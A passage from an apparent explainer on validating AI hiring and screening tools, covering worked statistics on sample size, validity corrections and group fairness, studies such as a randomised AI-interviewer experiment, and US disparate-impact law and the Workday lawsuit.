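Other researchers have had better results with richer material. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) had 33 people hold guided conversations with a language model, and the resulting scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with a standard questionnaire. With so few people, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* reports that models scoring video diaries and spontaneous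 streams of thought agreed with people's descriptions of themselves at least as well as established benchmarks, such as ratings by people who know them. Language models can therefore measure personality to some extent when people give them enough material. A vendor cannot use these findings to support scores from a cover letter, and job applicants have more reason to flatter themselves than people who keep a diary for researchers.

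Participants in the conversation study also rated the model's profile of them as accurate as the one from the questionnaire. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since people can recognise themselves in a vague or flattering description. According to Rhea and colleagues, Crystal's advertised accuracy of 80 percent rested partly on users' ratings and endorsements.

The call-centre manager could check the new application question on current staff. Suppose 40 agents write about helping someone who was upset, then take a mock call. If the tool's scores for their written answers correlate 0.10 with how they handle the call and 0.60 with the length of the answers, the tool is mostly rewarding length. An even easier test is to submit an answer that ought to fail. Rhea and colleagues report that their co-author Hilke Schellmann tried automated phone-interview software that produced scores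 for English competency even when the candidate spoke only German or Chinese.

These comparisons can show whether a proxy measures the trait it is named after, but not whether the job requires that trait. For example, a tool could measure extraversion extremely well in a call centre where quiet agents are just as good.

### Seeing whom each setting rejects

The manager can also run the settings on old applications before using them on new ones. In an invented example, 200 people applied for the last vacancy, and the manager's original three settings leave a shortlist of 40.

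| Setting | Applicants who fail it | Applicants who fail only this one | Shortlist without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years' experience | 122 | 50 | 90 |
| No employment gaps | 62 | 12 | 52 |
| Enthusiasm | 78 | 18 | 58 |

A tool's log may understate how many applicants fail a rule. If the software checks experience first, then gaps, and records only the first reason for each rejection, the log will show only 20 rejections for gaps, although 62 applicants fail that rule.

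Removing one setting at a time can also miss people. The applicant who had two good years and then cared for a parent fails both the experience rule and the gap rule, so they are still rejected if the manager drops only one. In this example, 20 applicants pass only if the manager drops both. The manager should try combinations of settings and read a random sample of all the rejections. Mixing in some accepted applications and hiding the tool's decisions would help, because a rejection is easier to justify when the reason is on the screen.

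Invented applicants are useful when a job is new or the old applications are too alike. The manager can submit the same application with and without a year off, or with two years' experience and then three, and see where the decision changes. Castleman and colleagues built pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design, and an employer can adapt these to its own job descriptions. The researchers describe good results on such pairs as necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

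A preview, like the method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, helps most when a rule is broader than its writer intended, but does little to correct a sincere false belief. Someone who thinks any gap is a sign of unreliability will read the 12 applications that failed only that rule and conclude that the tool is working correctly.

No published study appears to have shown employers which people each setting excluded and then measured whether their settings improved. The closest evidence is the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, but they did not test whether the revised criteria were better. A proper test would show the preview to a random half of managers and compare how well the people hired by each half later performed.

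### Why a sensible criterion can predict nothing

A criterion can pass all these checks and still be useless for choosing between applicants. SIOP (2022) treats job-related content, consistent scores and accurate prediction of later outcomes as separate minimum requirements for AI assessments.

A criterion can be essential to the job but predict performance poorly among applicants, probably most often because they hardly differ on it. Every call-centre agent needs to speak clearly, so all ten raters would call clear speech essential. But people who find speaking on the phone difficult seldom apply for these jobs. Suppose clear speech correlates 0.40 with good service among adults in general, and applicants vary only a quarter as much in how clearly they speak. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among applicants is about 0.11. The small remaining differences may be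 due to accents or bad microphones.

Training can have a similar effect. Agents cannot work without knowing the booking system, but if the company teaches it to everyone in the first week, knowing it beforehand may make no difference by the second month. Lawshe's question about what is essential does not reveal this, so the manager could also ask the raters how many applicants lack the characteristic, whether new agents pick it up quickly, and whether having more than enough of it makes an agent better.

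A characteristic can also help with one part of the goal and hurt another, as in the earlier example of charming agents who soon leave. The agents on the panel would be right that charm helps on a hard call, but they would be less likely to think of the charming colleagues who left.

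## Evidence from how the people hired later perform

To learn whether the new application question finds better agents, the call-centre manager has to compare people's scores with how they later do the job. The predictive form of this criterion-related study follows applicants forward in time:

1. The manager settles on the question, the scoring instruction and the outcome that will count as success, and changes none of them until the study ends.
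2. Every applicant answers the question and the tool scores the answers, but nobody involved in hiring sees the scores.
3. The company hires in its usual way.
4. After six months, supervisors who have not seen the scores rate the new agents, and the manager records who has left.
5. Someone plots the scores against the outcomes and calculates the correlation.

The concurrent form, which gives the question to current agents, takes weeks instead of a year. But current agents have no job at stake, so they have less reason to embellish, and they can draw on calls that a newcomer has never taken. This form also leaves out the agents who failed or resigned, so it is a poor way to predict who will leave.

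A vendor can measure how well its tool agrees with experienced recruiters much sooner than it can measure how hires perform. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reports that machine scores correlate with human ratings about as well as human raters correlate with each other, at around 0.60. That supports using the tool as a cheaper substitute for a recruiter, but it is very little evidence about job performance. Suppose the recruiters' judgements correlate 0.19 with performance, the average for unstructured interviews. If the tool's departures from those judgements are unrelated to performance, its correlation with performance is 0.60 × 0.19, or 0.11. If they are related, the correlation could be anything from −0.67 to 0.90.

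### How many hires a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real correlation, using a test that would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. The number of hires this takes is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) / (½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)))]² + 3

where *r* is the true correlation, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

| True correlation | Hires needed | Years at 40 hires a year |
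|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 780 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 47 | 1 |

The call centre hires 40 people a year. If the question's true correlation with performance is 0.20, a one-year study has a 23 percent chance of detecting it. An observed correlation of 0.20 among 40 hires is compatible with a true value from −0.12 to 0.48, so the manager could not tell a useful question from a slightly harmful one. With so few hires, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant. A manager who gets a significant result when the true correlation is 0.20 will therefore overestimate it by at least half.

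Waiting five years is also unrealistic, because the manager would have to keep the instruction unchanged and the vendor would have to keep the same language model throughout.

### Correcting the correlation

Two corrections can raise an observed correlation. *Addressing Systematic Overcorrection for Restriction of Range*, the 2021 manuscript behind the revised validity estimates, traces them to Pearson in 1903 and Spearman in 1904.

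Spearman's formula allows for an unreliable criterion. If two supervisors rate the same agents and their ratings correlate 0.60, a good part of each rating is noise, and noise lowers any correlation with it. Dividing by the square root of the reliability estimates what the correlation would be with error-free ratings:

0.20 / √0.60 = 0.26

Pearson's allows for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people an employer has already selected. If *u* is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among hires, then

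corrected r = u × r / √[1 + r² × (u² − 1)]

With an observed correlation of 0.20 and *u* of 1.5, this gives 0.30 / √1.05, or 0.29. Applying both corrections, starting with the one for reliability, gives 0.37.

The second correction is right only if the company's hiring narrowed the range of scores. In the predictive study above, nobody saw the scores, so the hires' scores should be about as spread out as the applicants', and there may be nothing to correct. Borrowing a *u* of 1.5 from another study would then inflate the result by almost half. Sackett and colleagues correct only when they have a sound basis for it. They report that some practitioners welcomed their lower estimates, because those practitioners had never matched the large published figures in their own studies and had wondered what they were doing wrong.

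Spearman's correction has a different weakness, because it removes only random noise. If every supervisor gives higher ratings to agents on quiet shifts, their ratings may agree closely and still reflect the shift, and the correction does not remove that bias.

Neither correction makes up for a small sample. When the manager divides the observed 0.20 by √0.60, the manager must also divide the ends of its range, so −0.12 to 0.48 becomes −0.15 to 0.62. A range-restricted study also needs more people. If the correlation is 0.20 among applicants and the scores of those hired are two-thirds as spread out, the correlation among hires is about 0.13, and detecting it takes about 430 people. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction* adds that the required numbers are usually substantially smaller when the employer selected on something related to the score rather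 than on the score itself.

### Borrowing evidence from other employers

When an employer has too little data of its own, psychologists have several ways of using data collected by others. All of them require the employer's tool to resemble whatever was studied in the other data, which is a problem if every manager writes a new instruction.

Validity generalisation starts from the observation that small studies disagree by chance. If many call centres used the same test, each hired 40 people and the true correlation was 0.20 everywhere, about one in ten would find a negative correlation. Schmidt et al. (1993) argue that psychologists who trusted a local study to measure validity in its own setting had failed to understand this. They instead average many studies and subtract the variation expected from chance. Suppose the observed correlations average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.18.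 Chance accounts for 0.024 of the 0.032 variance, which leaves a standard deviation of about 0.09 in the true correlations. The middle 80 percent of call centres would then have true correlations between 0.08 and 0.32, and a new call centre could adopt the test with some confidence before hiring anyone.

Schmitt (1984) found that much of the variation between studies was still unexplained after allowing for sample size, more than earlier work of this kind had suggested. The method also needs a category of predictor that means roughly the same thing in each study. "Structured interview" is a loose category but usable. An average across whatever instructions managers typed would combine good instructions with useless ones, so it would not help predict how well the next manager's instructions would work.

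An employer can also rely on one good study from a similar job. It shows through job analysis that its agents do much the same work as those in the study, then uses the same test in the same way. This works only while the employer does not change the settings, because a study of one scoring instruction is not evidence for another.

Even identical questions may not carry over well from one employer to another, according to *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026). The researchers studied three large employers in Mexico that used the same hiring platform: a consumer goods company, a coffee chain and a clothing retailer. New employees answered the same 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control before their employer began using the answers for hiring. Each employer then recorded who was still there after 90 days. The researchers used the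 resulting 8,119 records to train a separate model for each company.

The researchers judged the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who stayed than to a randomly chosen person who left. Random guessing gives 0.50. Each model scored between 0.855 and 0.914 on people from its own company who were not in its training data, but the models did no better than random guessing on the other companies' staff. When the researchers ran all three models on 172,242 later applications, the rankings from every pair of models were slightly negatively correlated, from −0.07 to −0.11. Among middling scorers, higher emotional control was associated with better retention at the clothing retailer than at the coffee chain, by 8 to 10 percentage points.

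The performance within each company is surprisingly good. If half the staff leave and scores follow bell curves, those AUCs correspond to correlations of about 0.60 to 0.70, compared with an average of 0.42 for structured interviews. Two models trained on separate halves of one company's data agreed only moderately about the later applications, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.45, so part of what each model learned may not last. The flexible models the researchers used can also pick up local quirks that a simple score would miss. Three companies are too few to show that scores never carry over between companies, but the result is a good reason to doubt a vendor that cites another customer's figures as evidence for its tool.

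Synthetic validity breaks a job into parts. A researcher might find that a test of patience predicts how well receptionists, nurses and shop assistants deal with upset people, and that a typing test predicts how well clerks update records. A call centre whose work consists of both tasks could combine the two results without running its own study. Suppose each test correlates 0.30 with its own part of the work, the tests and parts are otherwise uncorrelated, and the two parts matter equally. The sum of the two test scores then correlates 0.30 with overall performance. If the call centre drops the typing test, the correlation falls to 0.21.

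That calculation is possible before anyone is hired, so synthetic validity is the method best suited to operators who change the settings, provided they choose from parts that somebody has studied. It gives no figure for a new requirement such as "no gaps". Building up evidence on enough parts of enough jobs also takes a large research programme. Each part has to be the same thing in every job, and patience with a hospital patient may differ from patience with a caller who wants a refund.

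The vendor could also pool its customers' outcomes. Twenty call centres that each hire 40 people would supply 800 records in a year, enough to detect a correlation of 0.10. But if each centre writes its own instruction, the pooled figure describes the average instruction, and a centre with a bad one could wrongly conclude that its own works. Alidaee and colleagues could compare companies only because all three used identical questions, and they left out the platform's clients that had their own assessments. A vendor could keep a common core of questions for every customer, let each operator add others, and report evidence for the core separately.

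Some changes to a question's wording may be harmless. Using data from more than 50 organisations, Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, found that software trained to score answers to some questions about customer service could also score answers to new ones, especially under certain conditions. They judged the software by its agreement with expert raters, so the finding suggests that it can score answers to a reworded question but leaves open whether those answers predict performance.

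### Testing a formula on people it has not seen

A model can fit its training data by luck. If someone fits a regression to the performance ratings of 40 agents, using 20 facts about each agent that are unrelated to performance, its predictions will typically correlate about 0.7 with those ratings. For the next 40 agents, the correlation will be near zero. Cross-validation reveals this problem by fitting the model to some of the records, testing it on the rest, and repeating with different splits.

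Operators can make the same mistake without running a regression. Suppose the manager tries 20 different instructions on last year's 40 hires and keeps the one whose scores best match the ratings. If all 20 are useless and their scores are unrelated to one another, the best will still show a correlation of about 0.30. The spurious correlation would be smaller if the instructions were similar, but the manager should still test the chosen instruction on agents whose ratings weren't used to choose it.

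Cross-validation usually tests a formula only on more people from the same employer and the same period. The models at the three Mexican companies passed that test easily but failed when applied at another company.

### Whether a score means the same for every group

Differential prediction occurs when people from different groups who have the same score go on to perform differently on average. The standard test, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, set it out, fits one regression to everyone:

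performance = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × group + b₃ × score × group

"Group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If *b₂* is not zero, one group performs better than the other at a given score. If *b₃* is not zero, the line relating score to performance is steeper for one group. Suppose agents who score 70 get an average caller rating of 3.5 if they are under 40 and 3.9 if they are older. A single line might predict 3.7 for both, and with one cut-off, older applicants would need higher expected performance than younger ones to be hired.

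Studies of race more often find differences in *b₂* than in *b₃*, and a common line usually predicts better performance for minority candidates than their records later show. But the test depends on accurate performance records. If supervisors rate one group unfairly low, the score may appear too generous to that group when the ratings are at fault.

Zhang and colleagues also examined models that developers adjust to reduce differences in selection rates. They proved that, unless the ordinary model already meets the target, the adjustment almost always creates differential prediction, even if none of the original predictors has any. The adjusted model is not allowed to use race directly, but inferring race from other information helps it meet the target. Minority applicants whose records resemble those of majority applicants can then lose out, even though they may be among the best qualified.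 An employer may still prefer an adjusted model for its more equal selection rates, but it should not assume that the scores mean what they did before.

Small employers cannot run this test, because detecting the difference between a correlation of 0.30 in one group and 0.10 in another takes about 360 hires from each group.

### Learning about applicants the tool would reject

When a company runs a tool silently, as in the predictive study, it hires without knowing the scores, so it can see how some low scorers perform. It still can't see how the people its usual process also rejects would have performed. If recruiters have always turned away applicants with employment gaps, hardly any will be among the people hired during a silent trial.

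The most informative remedy is to hire some applicants at random from everyone who meets the legal and safety requirements, as the Army Air Forces did with their 1,311 pilots. The manager might fill four of the 40 places this way. If the tool's scores correlate 0.40 with the goal and the company normally takes the top 10 percent, the random hires will perform 0.70 standard deviations worse on average than the tool's picks. If the scores are useless, they will perform just as well on average. Four people a year at one call centre are too few to show much, but a vendor with 100 such customers would have 400.

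Some employers will find random hiring hard to accept, and a bad hire can harm callers and colleagues. Choosing applicants at random for interview is easier to accept and less risky, because the company can still reject anyone plainly unsuitable. However, the outcome measure is then only as good as the interview, unless the company also tracks how the people it hires perform.

A company gives up even less if it chooses at random only near the cut-off. With a pass mark of 70, it might draw lots among applicants who score between 65 and 75, since the tool can barely separate them. This shows whether the pass mark is sensible, but it is a weak test of the score as a whole. If the band covers half a standard deviation and the overall correlation between score and later performance is 0.40, the correlation inside the band is about 0.06, and detecting it would take about 2,000 hires.

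The manager could waive a rule such as the three-year minimum for a random half of applicants and compare the agents hired under each policy. To test the rule directly, the company could hire 20 people with less than three years' experience and 20 with more. Even this comparison would reliably detect only a very large difference in performance, about 0.9 standard deviations. A smaller study can still be worth doing if the manager treats the result as one piece of evidence and doesn't read "no significant difference" as proof that experience is irrelevant.

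### A randomised study of AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports the largest experiment close to the call-centre example. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines, and the researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Zhao and Wei report that 67,056 applicants were randomised, 53,660 of them in the direct comparison between human and AI interviewers. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a test of language and analytical skills.

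AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, 18 percent more people starting the job and 17 percent more still employed after one month, with no decline in the productivity of those hired. The retention gains were 16 to 18 percent for periods of up to four months, according to an October 2025 abstract from the Tinbergen Institute. According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about half of the firm's recruiters had expected people interviewed by AI to be less likely to stay.

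The retention figure covers everyone the researchers randomised, including those who got no offer, so most of the gain comes from the extra offers. In the August 2025 version of Jabarian and Henkel (2025), offers rose from 8.70 to 9.73 percent of applicants, about one more per hundred. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6 percent more likely to start the job and 6 percent more likely to be there after a month. This implies that, once people had started, the two groups were about equally likely to last the month. Chicago Booth describes the 6 percent retention gain as applying to people who had started, but the paper's figure applies to people who had accepted an offer.

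Counting every applicant lets the firm compare how many lasting employees each method produces from the same number of applicants, without knowing how the rejected ones would have performed. It also rules out the possibility that better applicants happened to get AI interviews. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended, but the researchers had registered the study in advance, and the firm had no role in the analysis.

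The experiment changed how the firm collected information but not its stated objective. The AI and the recruiters followed the same interview guide, and nobody tested a guide with different questions. The firm judged hiring quality by whether people started the job and stayed a month. The call-centre manager wants a year of good service, and would need to know whether those early outcomes predict it. The AI did not score or reject anybody, so the results do not validate an AI screening score.

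When an AI had done the interview, recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test. This shows that recruiters can change their standards without anyone adjusting a setting, so the policy that selects people may change even if the written objective stays the same.

The same design could test objectives directly. A large recruitment firm could randomly assign applicants to the manager's old instruction or the new one, then compare the people hired under each. To detect a rise in one-year retention from 50 to 60 percent, it would need about 390 hires per instruction. At the call centre that would take 19 years, but PSG hires enough people to make it practical.

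### What recent studies of AI scores have found

Campion reviewed nearly 20 studies of machine learning in selection, some of which checked scores against later job performance. In one, scores from automated video interviews predicted supervisors' ratings of call-centre and maintenance staff. In another, from the collection by Koenig and colleagues, a model predicted both the performance and the turnover of warehouse workers. Campion puts the typical correlation at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after, similar to tests of mental ability, and concludes that the evidence is enough to support using such tools.

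The uncorrected figure is safer to rely on. Raising 0.20 to 0.40 requires corrections slightly larger than the two worked through above, and the revised estimate for ability tests is only 0.31. The studies also mostly concern models that specialists trained on good data for a particular job, and they include no average for instructions that a manager wrote in a minute.

*Decision Traces* (Shafiq, 2026) reports a less favorable result for a "fit" score sold by Shafiq's own firm and used to hire insurance agents at a Fortune 500 company. For 7,055 agents hired before managers could see the score, its AUC for predicting who reached a sales target was 0.518, barely better than a coin toss. For 714 agents hired after managers began to see it, the AUC was 0.57. The difference may be due to chance, or managers may have given more help to agents with high scores. Shafiq argues that the score is still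 valuable because high scorers who quickly reached the target went on to sell much more, but that pattern depends on only 71 high-scoring agents and needs testing on new data.

The company had also screened applicants for insurance experience for years. Among the agents it hired, 28.0 percent of those with such experience on their profiles reached the target, compared with 33.7 percent of those without. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 3,597 résumé keywords Shafiq tested predicted success. This is unusually direct evidence against an operator's filter, but it comes only from people the company hired. Managers may have made exceptions for inexperienced applicants who impressed them in other ways, so inexperienced applicants in general might do less well.

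*Better Together* (2025) also used random assignment. Some recruiters received a report from a structured AI interview as well as the résumé, and they chose people with weaker résumé scores and stronger assessed skills. The researchers judged success by later human interviews and by whether applicants had found new jobs after five months. They did not observe long-run job performance.

### After the tool goes into use

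A study describes the applicants, the job and the model at one time. The people a model scores may later differ from those it learned from, for instance after the employer starts advertising on another job board. Developers call this covariate shift. Applicants also learn to use chatbots, and Campion warns that this could affect every written answer. The job may change too, if the call centre hands its simple calls to software and leaves agents with the angry ones.

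A before-and-after comparison is a poor way to find out whether a tool still works. At Shafiq's insurance company, the share of new agents who reached the sales target fell from 41.5 percent in 2022 to 21.1 percent in 2025, the year managers began to see the scores. Over the same period, the company more than doubled its hiring and the share of hires from one job board grew from 44 to 67 percent, so the score may have had nothing to do with the fall. Hiring a small group of applicants without the tool each year would have given the company a comparison group.

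The call centre will not have enough hires to notice a gradual decline. To detect a fall in the correlation from 0.30 to 0.10, the manager would need about 360 agents from before the change and 360 from after it, or nine years of hiring on each side. The manager can find other signs of trouble much sooner. Rescoring the same 50 old applications whenever the vendor updates the model would show within minutes whether the scoring has changed. Counting how many applicants pass each month, and how many answers earn full marks, would reveal a wave of chatbot-written stories. The manager also needs to record which instruction and model produced each score, or nobody will be able to match later outcomes to the settings that led to them.

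Once the manager starts hiring on the scores, the correlation among new agents will probably fall even if nothing has gone wrong. A tool with a correlation of 0.29 among applicants would have one of only 0.20 among hires whose scores are two-thirds as spread out. A manager who expected 0.29 might discard a tool that was working as well as before.

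## What law and professional standards require, and of whom

In most places, an employer may legally screen applicants with a requirement that does not predict job performance, as long as it does not exclude a protected group. The rules on hiring tools mostly concern whether groups of applicants fare differently, or whether someone has kept the right records.

| Rule | Does it require evidence that the objective is right? | Who has to act |
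|---|---|---|
| US federal guidelines, 1978 | Only once selection rates differ enough by race, sex or ethnic group | The employer, even if it relies on a vendor's study |
| New York City's audit law | No, only published selection rates | The employer |
| Connecticut's 2026 law | No, but the employer can't blame the AI | The employer |
| California's civil rights rules | Only as a defence to a discrimination claim | The employer, and vendors that screen for it |
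| EU AI Act | The tool must be accurate for the purpose its vendor states | Mostly the vendor |
| Professional standards | Yes, in every case | Whoever develops or uses the test, with no legal force |

### When US guidelines call for validity evidence

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied the ban to practices that apply the same rule to everyone but exclude one group more than another, an effect lawyers call disparate impact. Duke Power had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

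The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly, describe how an employer can show that a selection procedure is related to the job. They encourage every employer to use valid procedures but require a validity study only where a procedure has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. They do not cover age or disability.

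The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the call centre, and the manager's settings shortlist 25 men and 15 women. The ratio of the two rates is

15% / 25% = 0.60

which is well below 0.80. With 25 men on the list, the manager would have needed 20 women to reach the threshold.

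Chance matters a great deal with numbers this small. If the company had chosen the 40 names at random, the ratio would have fallen below 0.80 about 38 percent of the time, and a gap as wide as 25 to 15 would have occurred about 11 percent of the time. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. A national employer that shortlisted 25 percent of 5,000 men and 22 percent of 5,000 women would have a ratio of 0.88, but chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times.

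The agencies also look first at the whole hiring process. If a screening tool passes men and women at different rates, but later interviews offset the difference and the company hires both at the same rate, the agencies will not usually examine the tool separately. This policy covers only government enforcement, and the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not protect an employer from a claim about one step in the process.

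For anyone worried about misspecified objectives, the main weakness is that employers have to justify a criterion only if it rejects one sex or ethnic group at a higher rate than another. "No employment gaps" may well reject more women than men, so the call centre could have to justify it. The call centre would never have to justify a three-year minimum that turned away good agents of both sexes and every ethnic group at similar rates, however many it turned away.

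### What counts as evidence under the guidelines

If a selection procedure has adverse impact, the employer must support it with content, criterion-related or construct evidence, change it, or justify it in some other way the law accepts. The technical standards cover many of the errors that selection psychologists worry about. Applicants' test scores must not influence supervisors' performance ratings. An employer that tries many predictors and reports the few that worked should guard against chance results with a large sample or cross-validation. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking applicants.

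The standards also rule out content evidence for traits such as personality, common sense and leadership. The call-centre manager therefore could not defend "enthusiasm" by showing that eight of ten experienced agents thought it essential, and would need construct or criterion-related evidence.

An employer may use a vendor's validity study if its own staff do substantially the same work as the people in the study, but the employer remains responsible for complying. A procedure's name, its popularity, promotional literature and sellers' testimonials do not count as evidence of validity. Recruitment agencies that devise a screening procedure for a client have duties of their own, even if the client asked for a lower standard.

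### A validation study that failed in court

The Supreme Court examined a validity study closely in *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), applying an earlier version of the guidelines. The company used two tests of general ability, the Beta and the Wonderlic, to select people for skilled work at its North Carolina paper mill. Shortly before the trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who compared current employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings and found some significant correlations.

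The court found the study seriously defective. The Beta had significant correlations in only three of eight lines of work. Two supposedly interchangeable forms of the Wonderlic gave conflicting results in four job groups. Supervisors had judged which of two workers did the better job, so nobody could tell what criteria they used or whether they all used the same ones. The study also concentrated on jobs near the top of each line and on experienced white workers, while the company gave the tests to younger, less experienced applicants, many of whom were not white.

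Psychologists would now object to part of this reasoning, because results from groups as small as the study's vary a lot by chance. The criticism of the rankings has held up better, because a correlation with judgements that had no defined criteria is poor evidence about any particular goal. An employer would repeat that mistake by checking an AI score against managers' overall impressions of current staff.

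### The Justice Department's case against validation studies

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion for the EEOC, concluded on 9 June that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its central argument is that an employer liable for unequal results, whatever its intentions, has a reason to hire by race to avoid being sued, and that the government may not pressure employers to discriminate by race because it may not do so itself. On this view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

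The opinion concludes that selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and that an employer only has to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. It also concludes that applicants must both prove that a specific practice caused the difference between groups and identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and have less disparate impact.

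The opinion objects to validation studies partly because they are burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study. It calls the requirements incomprehensible to a typical employer, citing a 192-page guide to them, and argues that the cost discourages employers from trying new methods. It also dismisses the exemption for procedures without adverse impact, arguing that almost every practice affects some group more than another and that an employer often can't know whether it is exempt until it has done the analysis.

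Some of this criticism is fair, since a small call centre would need years of hires for a useful criterion-related study. But an employer does only one kind of study, so the three totals should not be added together, and some of the items are simple, such as the average and spread of the scores. The guidelines also let employers use studies done by others, run studies jointly or, when no study is feasible, choose procedures that are as job-related as possible.

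The presumption that employers' requirements are job-related is much harder to reconcile with the evidence, because most misspecified objectives have a plausible rationale. All three of the call-centre manager's original settings have one, so they would probably pass. The insurance company's experience requirement would probably pass too, despite Shafiq's evidence against it.

The opinion also makes it hard for applicants to prove their case. To show that another method would work as well as the employer's filter, they would need to know how well the filter works. The employer holds whatever performance records exist, and under the presumption it has little reason to create any.

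### The reply from former commission leaders

A group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, replied on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises their five arguments:

- Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination. Since 1964 it has also covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities.
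- The Supreme Court has long enforced both parts of the law without finding a constitutional conflict. The opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.
- A presumption that selection procedures are job-related contradicts the statute and would encourage employers to use criteria they have never justified.
- The opinion offers no evidence that the law pushes employers into decisions based on race, and a recent voting-rights ruling it relies on concerned a very different problem.
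- Disparate-impact law is one of the few legal reasons for employers to check automated systems, and the opinion would give them wide freedom to use untested AI tools.

The third argument seems the strongest. Since 1991 the statute has required an employer whose practice causes a disparate impact to "demonstrate" that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and a presumption in the employer's favor leaves it very little to demonstrate. The fourth argument goes too far, because the opinion does include an example. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. One case does not show how common such pressure is.

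Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that under the Civil Rights Act, the question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A selection psychologist would ask nearly the same question, but it arises in law only after the device has disadvantaged a protected group.

### Where the federal guidelines stand

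OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules in response to the opinion. The change took effect on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures based on a job analysis. This duty applies whether or not a procedure has adverse impact, so in one respect federal managers face a stricter requirement than private employers do under the guidelines.

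The EEOC's separate copy of the guidelines applies to private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027. Another proposal would end the duty to keep validation documents and records of selection rates. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the commission had given little explanation beyond saying that the guidelines predate the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December 2026.

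Rescinding the guidelines would leave Title VII in force. Rejected applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. As National Law Review points out, employers would keep the defence that a practice is job-related but lose the standard method of proving it. Courts might still use the guidelines' principles, because these reflect decades of research and earlier rulings. Employers could therefore still need their validation records.

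### Is the vendor responsible for its customers' screening?

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 after companies that used its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Mobley, who is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression, alleges that the software discriminated against him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

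In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants to pursue an age-discrimination claim together. In June 2026 she also refused to dismiss claims under California law. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that she did so because Workday has its headquarters in the state. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class status for other claims that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) links to both court filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer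 switches the features on and configures them. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Workday's argument depends on how much its customers decide. If one employer filtered by experience and another ignored the scores, their applicants may have too little in common for a single trial. But a feature that compares résumés with job postings plausibly works the same way for everyone, even though the postings differ. Evidence of what each customer could change, and what it did change, would help settle this and help show whether a harmful result came from the vendor's design or the operator's objective.

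A ruling against Workday would give vendors a strong reason to watch for filters that exclude protected groups, but less reason to worry about filters that are useless for everybody. The court may decide even the age claim without testing whether the scores predict good work, because an employer can defend against a disparate-impact age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. The Justice Department's opinion expressly does not cover age claims.

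### New York City's bias audits

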